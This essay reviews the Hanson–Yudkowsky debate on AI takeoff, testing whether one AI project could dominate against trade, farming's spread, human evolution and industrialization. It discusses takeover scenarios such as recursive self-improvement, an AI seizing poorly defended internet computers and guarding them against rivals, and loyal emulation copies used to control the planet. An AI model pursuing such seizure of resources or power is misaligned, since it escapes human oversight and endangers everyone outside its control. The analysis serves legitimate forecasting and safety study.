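He had made a related complaint in a 1999 essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, which he reposted during the debate. He wrote that futurists expect too much self-sufficiency. They picture space colonies that supply almost all their own materials and energy, factories that need no outside parts, and small groups whose research no longer depends on anyone else's. Isolated groups become more capable over time, but groups that trade remain far more capable.

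This cause carries over to AI better than the other two. A developer can hide a program on a private server, but the server needs chips made by other firms and a lot of electricity. A developer that alarmed its suppliers could lose both. This would not protect everyone equally. Trade within Western Europe did not save other peoples from colonization, and a country that supplies nothing to the AI industry would have little to withhold.

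Yudkowsky agreed that computing had so far followed Hanson's pattern, with no moment like 1945 when one country's lead gave it military supremacy. He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because it would have had no modern chip industry. He thought a molecular factory that could copy itself would be different because it "swallows its own supply chain", and more so if it came with a library of weapon designs. Leads in this technology might still stay small, he thought, if it arrived in stages, with each country's machines making 25 percent of their own parts, then 50, then 90. But as a group brings more of its supply chain and research inside, it has to wait less for others, and a close race becomes less stable.

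### What separates the best from the rest

In *Friendliness Factors* (November 2008), Hanson listed conditions that make one competitor much better than the others, using makers of lawn mowers and cell phones as examples. The list is more useful than the historical trend for thinking about AI because a forecaster can check each condition separately. It grew to fifteen items, several of which restate his causes of the historical trend. Leaks let rivals copy the best design, shared standards make leaked information easier to use, and interdependence lets a winner's suppliers gain too.

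A design is lumpy if its quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones. Lumpiness widens the gap between competitors because one lucky or brilliant team can leap ahead. Hanson thinks lumps large enough to do this are rare. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he points out that the most cited academic papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and says this pattern is the same in every field. He also recalls a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the biggest jumps accounted for little of the overall improvement. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was a lump, but no larger than others in seventy years of computing.

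Citations are a weak proxy here because they measure the attention a paper receives, not how much a machine improves. The locomotives are better evidence, but anyone could inspect that industry's products. Timing can also turn a modest step into a large lead. Hanson conceded that a group could gain enormous wealth if it alone found the last piece needed for emulations at a time when the computers to run them cost far less than human wages.

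Hanson also tried to estimate how many insights a takeover would need. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, but he thought even that was nowhere near enough for a project that started weak and unnoticed. He saw no evidence that there were so many powerful insights to find in AI, close enough together for each to lead to the next. He expected most progress to come from accumulated content, such as knowledge and specialized skills, which developers would share through common standards. Yudkowsky replied that AI systems differed too much in their internal design to exchange what they had learned.

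Large language models support parts of both views. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. Modern developers use a surprisingly similar method, training a fairly general architecture on huge amounts of text. But the text is human content, and Hanson had also told Yudkowsky that AI builders would have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage". Most leading developers use variants of the same basic architecture, the transformer, so they can more easily use one another's published ideas. On this point, Hanson's expectation of shared standards has held up better than Yudkowsky's expectation of incompatible designs.

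Cumulative advantage, another of Hanson's factors, means that winning one round helps a competitor win the next. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list but thought this one mattered especially for AI, and he added several more. His most important addition was recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. A lawn mower doesn't help its maker design the next one, while recursive self-improvement is the extreme case. He also expected bigger gaps between competitors when their designs differ widely, and when one can seize a resource and shut the others out. His example was an AI that takes over poorly defended computers on the internet and guards them against rival AIs.

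Other factors suggested for Hanson's list would narrow the gap between competitors. Competitors share more if they have similar values or if second place is still rewarding. Binding agreements to split the proceeds would reduce inequality between them afterward, and outside authorities could cap any one competitor's power. Hanson added many of these suggestions, but he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams that build tools.

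### Engelbart and the chain reaction

Hanson argued that if any small team could have improved its way to dominance, it was Engelbart's, yet that team did not become radically productive even at improving its own tools. He doubted that seeing modern software in advance would have helped Engelbart much. Useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

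Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have pulled far ahead of the rest of the world, but they drew different lessons from this. Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a pile of uranium, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split others. The reaction sustains itself only if each split causes, on average, at least one more. Engelbart's tools were far below that threshold because they helped with typing and editing, while the hard part of inventing still happened in people's heads. If Engelbart had expected a 20 percent improvement but had overestimated tenfold how much of a writer's effort went into struggling with the typewriter, the real gain would have been 2 percent.

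In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a tool makes a team 50 percent more productive. The team uses this gain to become another 10 percent more productive, and then a final 1 percent. It ends up about 1.7 times as productive as before, which is far too little to compete with an outside world with a thousand times as many brains. He argued that the result would be different if the tool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the work those outsiders do.

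Engelbart's failure is therefore good evidence about teams whose tools help people think, but much weaker evidence about machines that do the thinking. It is also an imperfect test of Hanson's imaginary firm, UberTool, because UberTool hoards its inventions, while Engelbart demonstrated his in public and never suggested that his team might take over the world. The mouse spread widely, but the benefits went to the whole economy.

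How much a project gains from its own discoveries depends on how much of its progress it produces itself. Yudkowsky supposed that a firm produces 1 percent of the progress it uses and gets the rest from outside. If its own researchers become 50 percent more productive, its overall progress speeds up by only half a percent. If the firm instead produced 80 percent of that progress, the same boost would speed it up by 40 percent. Hanson expected AI projects to stay much closer to the first case, because they would keep drawing on shared content and other people's work.

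## The agricultural revolution: how far farmers displaced foragers

Farming is the clearest case of a large rise in growth that nobody led. It began in several places and spread over thousands of years, mostly among people without writing or states. Hanson also took it as evidence that latecomers can learn a new way of life fast enough to survive its arrival. Geneticists have since recovered DNA from hundreds of skeletons from the period, and the results count against this claim.

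### Many beginnings and a slow spread

*Current perspectives and the future of domestication studies* (Larson, Piperno and colleagues, 2014) identifies at least eleven regions where people independently domesticated plants or animals, mainly 12,000 to 9,000 years ago and 7,000 to 4,000 years ago. The change was slow even within one region. Wild wheat, barley and rice scatter their seeds when ripe, and the cultivated plants took about 2,000 to 4,000 years to reliably hold their seeds until harvest.

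Europe has the best record of how farming then spread. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) compared the radiocarbon dates of 735 early farming sites with their distance from the places in the Near East where farming probably began. Farming advanced 0.6 to 1.3 kilometers a year, with no overall speeding up or slowing down, and took more than 3,000 years to reach northwestern Europe.

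A simple model, in which families grow and their children settle a little way off, gives almost the same speed:

v = √(a·m / T) / (1 + a·T/2)

Here *v* is the speed of the frontier, *a* is the yearly growth rate of the population on newly farmed land, *m* is the average squared distance that people move in a generation, and *T* is the length of a generation. The denominator accounts for children staying with their parents until they grow up, which slows the frontier. Anthropologists' data suggest growth of about 3 percent a year, typical moves of 30 to 47 kilometers and generations of 29 to 35 years. With these values, the formula gives a speed of 0.6 to 1.1 kilometers a year, so families looking for fields could have carried farming across Europe without any plan.

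A population growing 3 percent a year doubles in about 23 years, compared with the 900 years Hanson gives for the farming economy as a whole. Farming populations could grow that fast only while there was unfarmed land nearby, and older villages filled up. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* estimates that farming sites held two to eight times as many people as forager sites, but also finds population collapses across the continent after the first boom.

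The advantage in numbers may also have taken a long time to appear, although Hanson wrote in IEEE Spectrum that farming communities quickly came to hold most of the world's people. According to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, the earliest farming populations in the Near East grew only about as fast as forager populations in western North America, and farming's potential for explosive population growth is hard to detect for several thousand years. Women did have more children. One estimate in *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, based on a comparison of 200 cemeteries, is that births per woman in the Levant rose from 4.5 to 10. But more births don't necessarily make a population grow faster if more children die.

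### Checking Hanson's estimate against ancient DNA

In *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson gave a range of 20 to 50 percent for farmer ancestry in Europe, close to what geneticists had inferred from the DNA of living people. Pinhasi and colleagues list estimates of about 20 percent from the maternal line and 22 percent from the paternal line. They also list a reanalysis of the paternal data that gave 50 to 65 percent. DNA from skeletons is better evidence, because researchers can choose people who lived soon after farming arrived.

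Earlier ancient-DNA work had put the share of ancestry from the first farmers of Anatolia, in modern Turkey, above 75 percent across Europe. LaPolice, Williams and Huber (2025), in *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating*, studied 618 Europeans who lived between about 8,500 and 5,000 years ago and found that this share fell by about 7.6 percentage points for every 1,000 kilometers from where farming started. Some foragers therefore joined the farmers as they spread, but not many.

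To estimate how many foragers joined the farmers, LaPolice and colleagues simulated individual farmers and foragers who moved, had children, died and sometimes learned from each other. In the simulation that best matched the DNA, about one farmer in a thousand converted a forager each year. At that rate, a frontier village of a hundred people would gain about one convert a decade. If foragers joined only by having children with farmers, fewer than 2 percent of matings would have been between a farmer and a forager.

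The outcome was very sensitive to this rate. With more than three converts a year per thousand farmers, farmer ancestry ended up below half across most of the simulated map. Converts had children who farmed, and some of those children moved on with the frontier, so the effect of a little early learning compounded. Even if Hanson's figure had been right, most foragers might still not have learned in time, because the few who did could have left most of the descendants.

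In Britain, newcomers replaced the local foragers more completely than average ancestry figures suggest. Brace, Diekmann and colleagues (2019) studied 6 foragers and 67 people from the farming period that began around 4000 BC. On average, the farming-period people got about 74 percent of their ancestry from farmers of the Aegean region, and none got less than 56 percent. Most of the rest came from foragers on the continent, with whom the migrants' ancestors had mixed before reaching Britain. The British farmers had only about 10 percent more forager ancestry than early farmers in Iberia. Clear signs of recent mixing appeared only in western Scotland, where two people from one cave had forager ancestors perhaps four generations back.

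Farmers and foragers mixed more in other places, often long after they first met. Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers*, fitted simulations to 67 high-quality genomes from the route along the Danube. In the best model, mixing increased in each area for about 70 generations, though anything from 2 to 136 fits the data. *The spatiotemporal patterns of major human admixture events during the European Holocene* reports that forager ancestry in Iberia rose from about 9 to 20 percent after the farmers arrived. Some forager groups evidently survived the first wave and merged with the farmers later, as Hanson supposed, but they contributed much less than half of the ancestry.

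His African example is harder to test because most of the evidence comes from living people. Farming spread south of the equator mainly with speakers of Bantu languages, who set out from western Africa 6,000 to 4,000 years ago. In *Whole genomes from Angola and Mozambique*, Tallman, Sungo and colleagues (2023) sequenced the genomes of 300 people from Cabinda, in Angola, and 50 from Maputo, in Mozambique. They attributed 99 percent of the ancestry in the Cabinda group and 97 percent in the Maputo group to the Bantu-speaking migrants. Farther south, in Namibia, Botswana and South Africa, the migrants mixed much more with the people already there.

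In *The genetic legacy of the expansion of Bantu-speaking peoples in Africa*, Fortes-Lima, Burgarella and colleagues (2023) studied a broader sample of 1,763 living people from 14 countries and 12 ancient genomes. They also found that people had moved, not just languages or techniques, and that the migrants had gained significant ancestry from local groups in several regions. Foragers did not vanish everywhere, and the Hadza of Tanzania and several rainforest peoples probably descend from the earlier inhabitants. Hanson's range is too low for Europe and for at least parts of Bantu-speaking Africa. None of these studies covers Bali, his third example.

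### Later migrations

The first farmers of northern Europe were later displaced themselves. Herders from the grasslands north of the Black Sea began moving west around 5,000 years ago. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* dates two replacements in that country. Farmers arrived about 5,900 years ago and left little trace of the local foragers. Roughly 1,000 years later, immigrants with ancestry from the grasslands replaced the farmers just as abruptly.

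Britain also had a second replacement. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* reports that people who lived there after about 2550 BC carried the same eastern ancestry. Armit and Reich (2021), in *The return of the Beaker Folk?*, describe a massive population turnover around that time.

Because of these later migrants, living Europeans are a poor measure of what farming did for the first farmers. The newcomers lowered the farmers' share of the population, but not because foragers had caught up. LaPolice and colleagues therefore left out anyone with more than 5 percent steppe ancestry. No one can yet make the same correction for most of Africa. Fortes-Lima and colleagues found hints that later Bantu-speaking groups followed the same routes as earlier ones. If so, some of the replacement in their data would be farmers replacing other farmers.

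Being early to farming also gave less lasting protection than one might expect. Denmark's first farmers held the country for about as long as it took the farming economy to double.

### What remains of Hanson's decline

Hanson's declining trend depends partly on a sharp drop in the leaders' gains between the rise of humans and farming. If incoming farmers often replaced three-quarters or more of the locals, that drop was much smaller than he thought, at least in those places. He also switched measures, giving the newcomers' share of the local population for farming but the change in Western Europe's share of world population for industry.

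On a world scale, farmers gained less than early humans had, because no one group of farmers replaced all the others. This was more because farming started in so many places than because foragers copied it quickly. At one kilometer a year, farmers from the Near East would have needed six or seven thousand years to reach northern China, so people there had time to domesticate millet on their own first.

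The ancient DNA therefore fits a pattern in which a leader's gains depend on whether others reach the same stage independently before the leader arrives. It does not support a steady decline in first-mover advantage. For AI, how fast the leader expands would then matter at least as much as how easily rivals can copy it.

### Why foragers lost their land

Farmers displaced foragers mainly because farmland feeds many more people than the same area of hunting ground. Tsoupas and colleagues estimate that the farmers' effective population, a genetic measure of how many people were having children, was about five times the foragers'. Suppose 30 farmers move into a valley that can support 100 foragers or 500 farmers. If their number grows by 3 percent a year, they outnumber the foragers after about 40 years and fill the valley in less than a century. Their fields and herds take up the land the foragers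 lived from, so they can displace the foragers without winning a battle.

Archaeologists have found massacre sites and mass graves from the early farming centuries in central Europe. But the simulations that best fit the DNA had only limited competition between farmers and foragers, and the two often lived near each other for a long time. In central Poland, foragers with no farmer ancestry lived beside farmers as late as 4300 BC, according to *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland*.

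Foragers could have taken up farming, and some did. In Anatolia, local foragers became the farmers whose descendants later spread into Europe. People on the continent near Britain and Denmark were farming for about a thousand years while foragers still lived in both places. Those foragers could have adopted crops and livestock without repeating the millennia of domestication, but most did not do so in time, and we cannot tell why from DNA. A family that wanted to switch needed seed, livestock and cleared ground. While land was still plentiful, the family had little reason to think that its neighbors' grandchildren would need all of it.

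The farmers had no common plan either. Their frontier moved about 30 kilometers in a generation, and they reached Britain more than two thousand years after farmers first entered Europe. No chief could send orders over such distances, and a family that cleared a field gained only that field.

### Displacement without a victor

Displacement and victory were separate outcomes in the history of farming, though arguments about AI often conflate them. A group is displaced when its members lose their land or livelihood and leave few descendants. An actor, such as a ruler or an organization, is victorious when it can choose an aim and impose it on others. Farmers displaced foragers across much of Europe and Africa, but no farmer or village imposed its aims on that scale.

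Competing AI systems with different owners could likewise displace people without anyone gaining a decisive strategic advantage or intending the result. A treaty against world domination would not prevent this, because no party would be breaking it.

People today have one advantage over the foragers in that they own the land, power stations and computers that AI systems need, and have courts and governments to defend their ownership. Foragers had nothing comparable, and they probably couldn't see the change coming, since it took many lifetimes.

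The comparison is weaker as evidence that AI would produce no single winner. Early farmers stayed divided partly because they could not communicate or act together over long distances. AI systems can exchange messages across the world in under a second, and thousands of them may be copies of one program working for one owner. Yudkowsky remarked that farming is too low a standard for comparison with AI. Farmers had the same kind of brain as the foragers they displaced, and their advantage was that they could get more food from the same land.

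## The rise of humans as a case of one winner taking everything

Yudkowsky relied on the first self-copying molecule and the human brain as precedents, rather than farming. In both cases, the process of invention itself changed. Each began small and unimpressive and ended up shaping almost everything around it. He argued that a single AI project might do the same to the rest of the world.

### Two earlier takeovers

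The first replicator was a molecule that made copies of itself with occasional errors. Versions that copied well became common, new errors arose in those versions, and a few of the errors made them copy even better. This was a cumulative search for things that are good at copying themselves. Before life began, nothing in the universe accumulated improvements this way. A star that burned longer than its neighbors, for example, did not make the next star more likely to last.

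Yudkowsky calls natural selection and human thought optimization processes, and measures the power of such a process by how small a target it can hit among a vast number of possibilities. If you rearranged the atoms of a car at random, you would almost never get anything that could carry you. Both processes regularly produce things this improbable, but human thought does it much faster.

On this view, the amount of material matters very little. Yudkowsky imagined replacing a few tons of the first replicators with a few dozen modern cells. Life would have lost nearly all its mass but gained billions of years of evolution. The mass would have returned after about sixty doublings, which well-fed bacteria can manage in a few days. He distrusted Hanson's growth curves, which track population and output, partly because a project could be tiny by any economic measure and still be about to out-invent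 everyone.

For hundreds of millions of years, animal brains were much weaker designers than natural selection. What a cat learns disappears when the cat dies, and a beaver can build a dam but can't work out how to build a beehive. Humans can design an enormous range of things and pass the designs on, so their work accumulates. They are also much faster than natural selection, which takes hundreds of generations to have much effect and millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

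Yudkowsky wrote an imaginary dialogue between two observers of early hominids, the human branch of the ape family. The Believer predicts that brains will someday design complex machines within centuries. The Skeptic finds this absurd, because animals have had brains for ages without doing so and hominids have no equivalent of the cell's machinery for building things. The Skeptic also expects chimpanzees to share in any progress, reasoning that they have about 95 percent of the hominids' genome and so should be about 95 percent as good at trading ideas, and that even a weak partner is usually worth trading with. The Believer answers that explaining an idea to a chimpanzee would take more effort than the chimpanzee's contribution would be worth.

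The Skeptic was wrong about hominids, but the same objections would have been right about crows, dolphins and elephants. The dialogue therefore shows that such a break with the past can happen, but not how likely the next one is.

### How much the brain had to change

A chimpanzee's brain has a volume of about 400 cubic centimeters, and a human's averages about 1,350. In 2008, Yudkowsky roughly estimated that humans have three times the brain and six times the prefrontal cortex, the part behind the forehead, of a typical primate of our size. The first figure is about right, but researchers still dispute whether our prefrontal cortex is unusually large for a primate brain as big as ours. He also wrote that humans share 95 percent of their DNA with chimpanzees, which is about right if one counts inserted and deleted stretches as differences. Where the two genomes line up, only about 1.2 percent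 of the individual letters differ.

Hominid brains grew slowly. Three million years ago, australopiths had brains of about 450 cubic centimeters, only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's. Brain size has roughly tripled since then, doubling about every two million years. Yudkowsky's figure of a fivefold increase in five million years was too high. By 300,000 years ago some people had brains as large as ours, yet they and their descendants lived by hunting and gathering for nearly all the time since.

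Yudkowsky drew two lessons from the comparison. The first is about hardware. A chess program that searches through moves usually needs several times as much computing power for each equal step up in playing strength. If intelligence in general were like that, a brain three times as large should have made only a slight difference. Evolution got from something like a chimpanzee to a human with a modest increase in brain size and some better wiring, so Yudkowsky saw no sign that each further step requires exponentially more hardware. Greater numbers can't make up for the difference either, because four chimpanzees together can't do what one human can. An AI that spread from one computer to five thousand within minutes might therefore gain much more than a company does by hiring more people.

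The second lesson is that there may be a threshold at which a mind suddenly becomes far more capable, like a machine that starts to work when its last gear is in place. He called the evidence for this only a light suggestion, since a few million years is long enough for many changes to accumulate. In his alternative account, "we fell up the stairs", with one improvement leading to the next. Getting better at guessing what others were thinking might have helped hominids think about themselves. That might have made language possible, language might have led to politics, and politics would have favored those who could outwit their rivals.

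Yudkowsky also pointed to the sudden appearance of more sophisticated tools a few tens of thousands of years ago. This change now looks less sudden, because archaeologists have found shell beads and engraved pigment in Africa that are tens of thousands of years older than European cave art. Part of the apparent revolution was the arrival in Europe of people who already had these skills.

Hanson agrees that the changes to the brain were modest. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that researchers studying human uniqueness trace language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements, with no clear difference in brain architecture. Evidence of an important architectural difference between human brains and those of other primates would influence his view. He thinks intelligence consists of many tools, most of them fairly specialized, and that human power comes from accumulating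 and sharing them.

The evidence partly supports both men. A person who grew up without other people would not invent farming, let alone fly to the Moon, which favors Hanson. However, chimpanzees raised in human homes learned dozens of signs but never joined in the culture around them, so a shared culture helps only if a brain is able to learn from it.

A small improvement in learning can have a large effect on how much culture a group keeps. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay about the human comparison, makes this point with work by the researchers Lewis and Laland on how skills pass from one person to the next. If each learner copies a skill successfully with probability *p* and then teaches one other person, the average number of people who ever hold the skill is

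1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

The skill lasts for ten people on average when *p* is 90 percent, twenty when it is 95 percent, and a hundred when it is 99 percent. In a real group each person can teach several others, so skills are less likely to be lost than the formula implies. But the formula shows how gradual changes in the brain could have produced an abrupt change in what people knew.

If this was the main cause of the human leap, AI may not be able to repeat it. Computers already copy files almost perfectly, and developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing from the beginning. An AI could still gain a great deal from thinking better, but it has already gone from having almost no culture to having plenty.

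### What evolution was selecting for

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano begins his reply to the human comparison by arguing that designing technology, doing science and building up a culture have very little to do with a chimpanzee's success. Natural selection had therefore never worked on these abilities, so a few simple changes to the chimpanzee brain might greatly improve them.

Suppose a farmer's family breeds cattle only for meat for many generations and then starts to breed them for milk. Milk yield may shoot up at first because nobody had been selecting for it. We could infer little from that jump about how fast yields would rise on a dairy farm that had always bred for milk.

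In passages quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Christiano adds that evolution can't select for skills because they will matter to distant descendants, and that it acts mainly on individuals. Human intelligence is extremely good for groups, but an individual gains much less from it, and almost nothing from passing knowledge on to the next generation. AI developers, by contrast, try to make their systems useful at every stage. Christiano expects them to find the simple changes early, while the systems are still weak in other ways, so that usefulness rises fairly smoothly.

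The same essay accepts that chimpanzees have fairly good general and social skills, and asks why they lack the cultural ones, such as language, imitation and teaching. It considers three explanations and gives rough odds for each being the most important:

| Why chimpanzees lack cultural skills | Odds | What this would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are not much use to a less capable animal | 40 percent | Abilities could become valuable abruptly |
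| The skills are useful, but selection does not directly favor them | 45 percent | Supports Christiano's reply |
| The skills are too complex to evolve without other abilities in place | 15 percent | Abilities could arrive abruptly once others exist |

Even by this sympathetic estimate, Christiano's explanation has slightly less than a 50% chance of being the main one. The difficulty is that chimpanzees have some altruistic habits, which probably began among close relatives and spread from there. If a simple form of culture would have been even more useful, it is odd that it did not spread the same way.

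Developers might also miss something simple, as evolution did. Many AI researchers gave up on neural networks, the basis of modern AI, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of the detailed design to automatic training, which improves whatever they can measure. If they can't measure the ability they most want, training may neglect it for years. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives only a 30 percent chance that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change.

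It gives a 50 percent chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. A reply on the Alignment Forum, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, argues that such changes must have existed, or humans could not have evolved. The question is then whether AI developers would overlook the equivalent changes. The reply allows for one exception, in which evolution needed fifty lucky mutations at once. We could not tell from our own existence how unlikely that was, because only a species that had been so lucky would be around to ask. Yudkowsky discusses this selection bias in a section of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*.

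In his 2021 reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky conceded that AI might follow a different curve because developers aim at general ability. But he thought the human case still showed something about minds that doesn't depend on what evolution was selecting for. Brains that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other people could also build nuclear reactors, and evolving them from something like a chimpanzee took relatively few added genes. He concluded that a small change to some designs for minds can open up a huge range of new abilities, and that AI developers may come across such a design.

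He also denied that an early version with most of a technology must have a fair share of its effect. Chimpanzees have nearly all of the human brain's machinery, but none has travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. A year before Bitcoin, no currency with nearly all of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. He thought Christiano had found reasons to discount the examples of sudden change but had given little positive evidence that AI would develop smoothly.

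The point about small changes is good, and it still stands after Christiano's reply. The argument from Bitcoin is much weaker, because people remember the inventions that made sudden leaps. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* acknowledges that such leaps have been rare in the histories of other technologies that AI Impacts examined.

Events since 2021 have partly supported each side. Language models became useful to hundreds of millions of people while they still failed at things most adults find easy, so AI never went through a long stage of being as economically useless as a chimpanzee. Christiano's argument implies this. But Yudkowsky expected regulation and habit to keep world economic growth close to normal until very late, and so far it has stayed there.

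### Improvements that feed back

Humans did not rise by rewriting their own minds, so Yudkowsky based his argument about self-rewriting AI on a difference between AI and evolution. Natural selection has produced enormously complex creatures, but its procedure of mutation, reproduction and selection has hardly changed. The main exceptions were cells, DNA and sex, and he thought each had begun a new age in the history of life.

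He compared this to an investor who spends the interest from a bond. If *m* is the yearly rate of return, the interest after *t* years adds up to m·t times the original investment. If the investor puts the interest back in, the total grows exponentially:

dy/dt = m · y, so y = e^(m·t) for an initial investment of 1

An investment earning 5 percent a year for a century yields five times the original sum in interest if the interest is spent, but grows to about 148 times that sum if the interest is continuously reinvested. In Yudkowsky's account, evolution improved hominid brains at a steady or somewhat accelerating pace, while the way evolution itself worked stayed the same. He expected an AI that used its improvements to improve itself further either to fizzle out or to take off, because smooth growth would require returns to diminish at just the right rate.

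Feedback alone is not enough, as two of his own examples show. An optimizing compiler is a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20 percent faster and uses the saved time to look for more savings. On generous assumptions, the total gain rises from 20 percent to 24, then to 24.8, and never exceeds 25.

The other example is EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built around 1980. It used rules of thumb to solve problems and could revise those rules, including the ones it used for revising rules. It became champion at a space-war game called Traveller without having played against a person. Lenat helped by weeding out bad rules, but after a while the program stopped finding useful improvements. Yudkowsky thought it lacked insight, by which he meant knowledge that makes a whole class of problems easier, as calculus did for physics. He expected the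 real takeoff to begin when an AI could do AI research the way human researchers do.

EURISKO is therefore evidence against rapid self-improvement in a weak system, but neither it nor human evolution can show whether there is a threshold or where it lies. Measurements of how much AI now speeds up AI research are much better evidence about this step than any comparison with apes.

Yudkowsky's argument that rapid improvement would lead to a single winner also depended on the improvements staying inside the project that made them. He thought even two copies of the same program would have trouble exchanging what they had learned. If each formed its own ideas about an apple on first seeing one, their thoughts would in effect be in different languages. Exchange would be harder still between programs with different designs. On this reasoning, a project that improved faster than its rivals could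 keep nearly all of the benefit and pull further ahead.

Hanson thought the two precedents supported him instead. He thought life gained its enormous lead over nonlife, and humans over animals, mainly because innovations were hard to pass across those boundaries. He asked Yudkowsky what would stop one AI's discoveries from spreading to others in the same society. Incompatible designs are a weak answer now that the leading systems share so much of their architecture.

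### From a winning species to a winning actor

Neither the first replicator nor humanity as a whole could make plans. Yudkowsky himself wrote that evolution was what really took over the world, since few copies of the first replicator are still around. Its descendants have been eating one another ever since, and humans, who won as a species, spent much of the time competing with each other.

Neanderthals are a better test than chimpanzees of what happens between close rivals. Their brains were as large as ours, and they lived in Europe and western Asia for hundreds of thousands of years before disappearing about 40,000 years ago. Most people whose ancestors lived outside Africa get about 2 percent of their DNA from Neanderthals, and most Africans get much less. Some people in Oceania and the Philippines also get a few percent from Denisovans, another extinct kind of human. Judged by surviving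 DNA, modern humans replaced their rivals more completely than farmers replaced foragers in most of Europe.

But the first modern humans to reach a region were often not the ones who won. One skull suggests that they reached Greece as early as 210,000 years ago, though some researchers dispute this, and a jawbone puts them in Israel about 180,000 years ago. Neanderthals later lived in both places. Some of the modern humans who entered Europe around 45,000 years ago also died out and left no descendants that geneticists can detect today. Even a forecaster who knew which species would win would have struggled to say which of its groups would.

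No band could have kept the advantage to itself in any case. A useful mutation could not pass to chimpanzees, but it passed easily between human groups whenever their members had children together. Suppose each copy of a gene gives its carriers a small advantage *s* in surviving children. In a population of *N* people, the gene takes roughly this many generations to spread to nearly everyone:

t ≈ (2/s) · ln(2N)

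A gene that gives its carriers a 1 percent reproductive advantage would take about 2,000 generations, or 50,000 years, to spread through a population of ten thousand people. In that time, bands would have split, merged and married into one another many times. By the time the gene had made much difference to the world, it would not have belonged to any particular group.

Rival AI projects are related to each other more as neighboring human bands were than as humans were to chimpanzees. They use similar methods, hire from the same pool of people and can often work out what the others have done. The rise of humans is therefore decent evidence that AIs in general could far surpass people, as humans surpassed other apes, but poor evidence that one project would far surpass the rest. A forecaster who expects one project to do so needs some further reason to think AI would differ from the human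 case.

A very short takeoff would be one reason to expect a single AI project to take everything. A hominid band a thousand years ahead of its neighbors on a path that took three million years would have led by only about 0.03 percent of the path. An AI project three months ahead in a five-year takeoff would lead by 5 percent. If the takeoff lasted a week, the same three-month head start would let the project finish before its rival started. The forecast therefore depends on the length of the takeoff, and we can't infer that length from the rise of humans because everything in it happened so slowly.

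The other reason would be that copies share goals. The trillions of cells in an animal's body have nearly the same genes, divide up the work and mostly cooperate. Human groups cooperate less reliably. Carl Shulman argued during the 2008 debate that brain emulations could change this. Instead of hiring thousands of experts with their own ambitions, a project could copy a few carefully chosen people and have millions of workers who began with exactly the same aims. It could test copies for loyalty, and restore them from saved versions before their views drifted apart. With enough computers, such a workforce could lobby governments, monitor populations and extend one state's control over the planet.

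Hanson doubted that copies would be so united. He pointed out that twins fight and that people with the same ideology split into factions. Even perfect copies can have conflicting aims if each wants money or survival for itself. Copies would cooperate more reliably if they all cared about the same outcome, regardless of which copy achieved it.

Shulman replied that Hanson's own forecast seemed to need very obedient emulations, because owners would regularly shut down millions of them when their skills went out of date, and the emulations would have to put up with it. Shulman argued that if owners could control emulations that well, one owner could also use an obedient population to take over the world. Hanson answered that societies have often accepted terrible inequality without becoming totalitarian, and that the power to repossess a machine or check a worker's record falls far short of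 what a world dictator would need.

Shulman's argument is stronger on what a single owner could do with loyal copies. But Hanson forecasts many owners, and reliable control would be available to all of them. If several states each had millions of loyal copies, each might become more united than any state in history and still have to deal with the others.

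## The Industrial Revolution as a transition that no single country controlled

Britain industrialized first and led the world in manufacturing for most of a century, but it never came close to ruling France, Germany or the United States. People who expect AI to leave power divided among several states or companies therefore often compare it to the Industrial Revolution. The comparison is less comforting for everyone outside the leading group, because by 1914 a handful of industrial countries ruled or dominated much of the rest of the world.

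### Many inventors, and the same thing faster

The new machines came from many people who built on one another's work, and no workshop had a discovery that made all the others irrelevant. Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 had pumped water out of mines for half a century before James Watt found a way to make it burn far less coal. Watt's patent held back his rivals until 1800, but other engineers in Britain and the United States then developed the high-pressure engines that he had opposed. Three different inventors improved spinning with the jenny, the water frame and the mule.

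In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the AI forecaster Kokotajlo (2019) describes how people apply this history to AI. They expect many projects to make steady progress, trade and theft to spread that progress, and weaker projects to join forces against any front-runner. Kokotajlo disagrees with them about how safe this would be. He had recently heard Christiano say that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster".

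Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of a technology first, because it is easier to build. AI slightly less capable than an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, providing almost as much growth and military power. Whoever built the incredibly intelligent AI would then face rivals who were nearly as strong.

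The slogan covers a wide range of speeds. Angus Maddison estimates that world output grew by a little under 1 percent a year between 1820 and 1870, a rate that doubles output in about 75 years. Ten times that rate would double output in seven or eight years, and a hundred times would double it in nine months. Christiano's test for a slow takeoff is that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A four-year doubling falls between those two speeds and requires average growth of about 19 percent a year.

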